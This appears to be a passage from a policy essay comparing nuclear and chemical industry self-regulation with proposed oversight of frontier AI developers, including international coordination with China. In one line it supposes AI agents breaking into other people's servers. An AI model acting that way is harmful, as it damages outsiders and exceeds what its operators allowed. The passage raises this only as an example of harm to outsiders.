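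In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how it worked. Teams that included engineers from other companies spent about two weeks at a plant, then graded it. The institute told the assembled chief executives how each plant had done, so the head of a badly run company was embarrassed in front of the people whose opinion mattered most to him. The industry's insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums. By the end of the 1980s, reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns, though new government rules were part of the reason.

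Embarrassment was not always enough to make a company change. The institute complained for years about the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left the following year. The institute's inspectors knew more than the regulator did, but the company's managers had a reason to listen to them because the regulator could close the plant.

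#### A code without sanctions

The chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours, but at first they reported their own progress, and the association didn't punish those that fell short.

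*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Members of the programme tended to pollute more than their peers to begin with, and they improved more slowly than non-members. A programme that is easy to join can attract companies that want its good reputation as cover, and without sanctions, nobody forces them to meet its standards once they have joined.

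Later research complicates the story in a useful way. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air emissions by about 16% relative to comparable plants. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, published the same year, they estimated that it cut accidents by roughly two thirds. Accidents wreck the company's own plant and injure its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If both estimates are right, Responsible Care served the industry interest rather well and the social interest badly. (The association later required outside certification, so these results are about the programme's early form.)

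#### What carries over to AI

AI developers could copy the nuclear inspections more easily than most industries could. There are only a few developers, they employ most of the people best able to judge a frontier model, and they too have near misses that rivals could learn from. Public anger at one company can also hurt the rest, as it did after Three Mile Island.

But nuclear operators had little to gain from one another's problems. Most sold electricity as regional monopolies, so a plant that shut for repairs lost no customers to the plant whose engineers had inspected it. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see secrets worth billions of dollars, so AI developers would need inspectors who work for none of them, and fewer qualified people would be available. Since 1975, federal law had also made every reactor owner share the cost of a major accident at any reactor. No such law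 covers AI developers, so Google doesn't have to pay when OpenAI's agents break into somebody's servers.

The greatest difference is that a nuclear company needs a licence from a regulator to operate and can lose it, whereas American developers need no licence to train or sell a model. The accord and, for now, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have inspectors but no regulator to back them with the power to shut anything down. In that respect both look more like early Responsible Care. King and Lenox's result means that signing the accord is poor evidence of care, though it doesn't prove that signers will do worse than Microsoft and Amazon, which stayed out.

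The chemical studies also suggest that an evaluator should look for failure first in harms to outsiders, such as help with weapons or attacks on other people's computers. The evaluator should assess these harms separately, because the accord may well reduce faults that embarrass the companies or harm their customers, and an average over all incidents could then improve while harms to outsiders got worse.

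### The international gap

Even a strict American law would leave out developers that answer to another government. Suppose Chinese developers contribute a third of the cumulative hazard behind Gan's 75%, and American rules remove all of the rest. If the Chinese developers keep to the same pace, the chance of catastrophe is still

1 − 0.25^(1/3) = 37%.

The rules would halve the risk, which is a good reason to have them, but no improvement in American auditing could lower it further.

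National rules can reach foreign developers to some extent. A government can require any model sold in its market to pass the same tests, wherever the developer is based. That works on a Chinese company that wants American or European customers, though the company can give up those customers if the tests would cost more than the sales are worth. The requirement works less well on published weights, because users can download them from abroad, and it has little effect on what a foreign developer does with a model before release.

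Chatham House, a British think tank, sees little prospect of closing the gap by treaty for now. In its view, the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through international agreements when it can regulate them at home, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. International bodies mostly lack enforcement power, and the need for consensus tends to weaken United Nations agreements. Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis.

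The point about American incentives seems incomplete, because domestic regulation can replace a treaty only where the danger comes from American developers. To reduce the danger from developers elsewhere, the United States would have to offer China something in return for restraint, and the obvious thing to offer is American restraint.

The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but that President Trump rejected further cooperation days later "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" He also said that the race would have a winner and no second place. If he is right that only the winner benefits, the two countries may be in a prisoner's dilemma, and the incident channel won't change that. But if a disaster would hurt both of them badly enough,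 they are in an assurance game, and learning of each other's accidents through the channel could help them build the trust they need.

Nuclear power again offers a partial precedent. Three years after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, the companies and ministries that ran nuclear plants on both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow, and engineers began to visit one another's plants. They did this without a treaty on inspections. They had no power to punish a bad operator, and they weren't competing to build anything first, so their example is a much better guide to how American and Chinese developers could share accident reports than to how they could agree to slow down. For an agreement to slow down, each government would need evidence of the other's pace that doesn't depend on reading its models, perhaps from counting chips and measuring the electricity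 that large data centres use.
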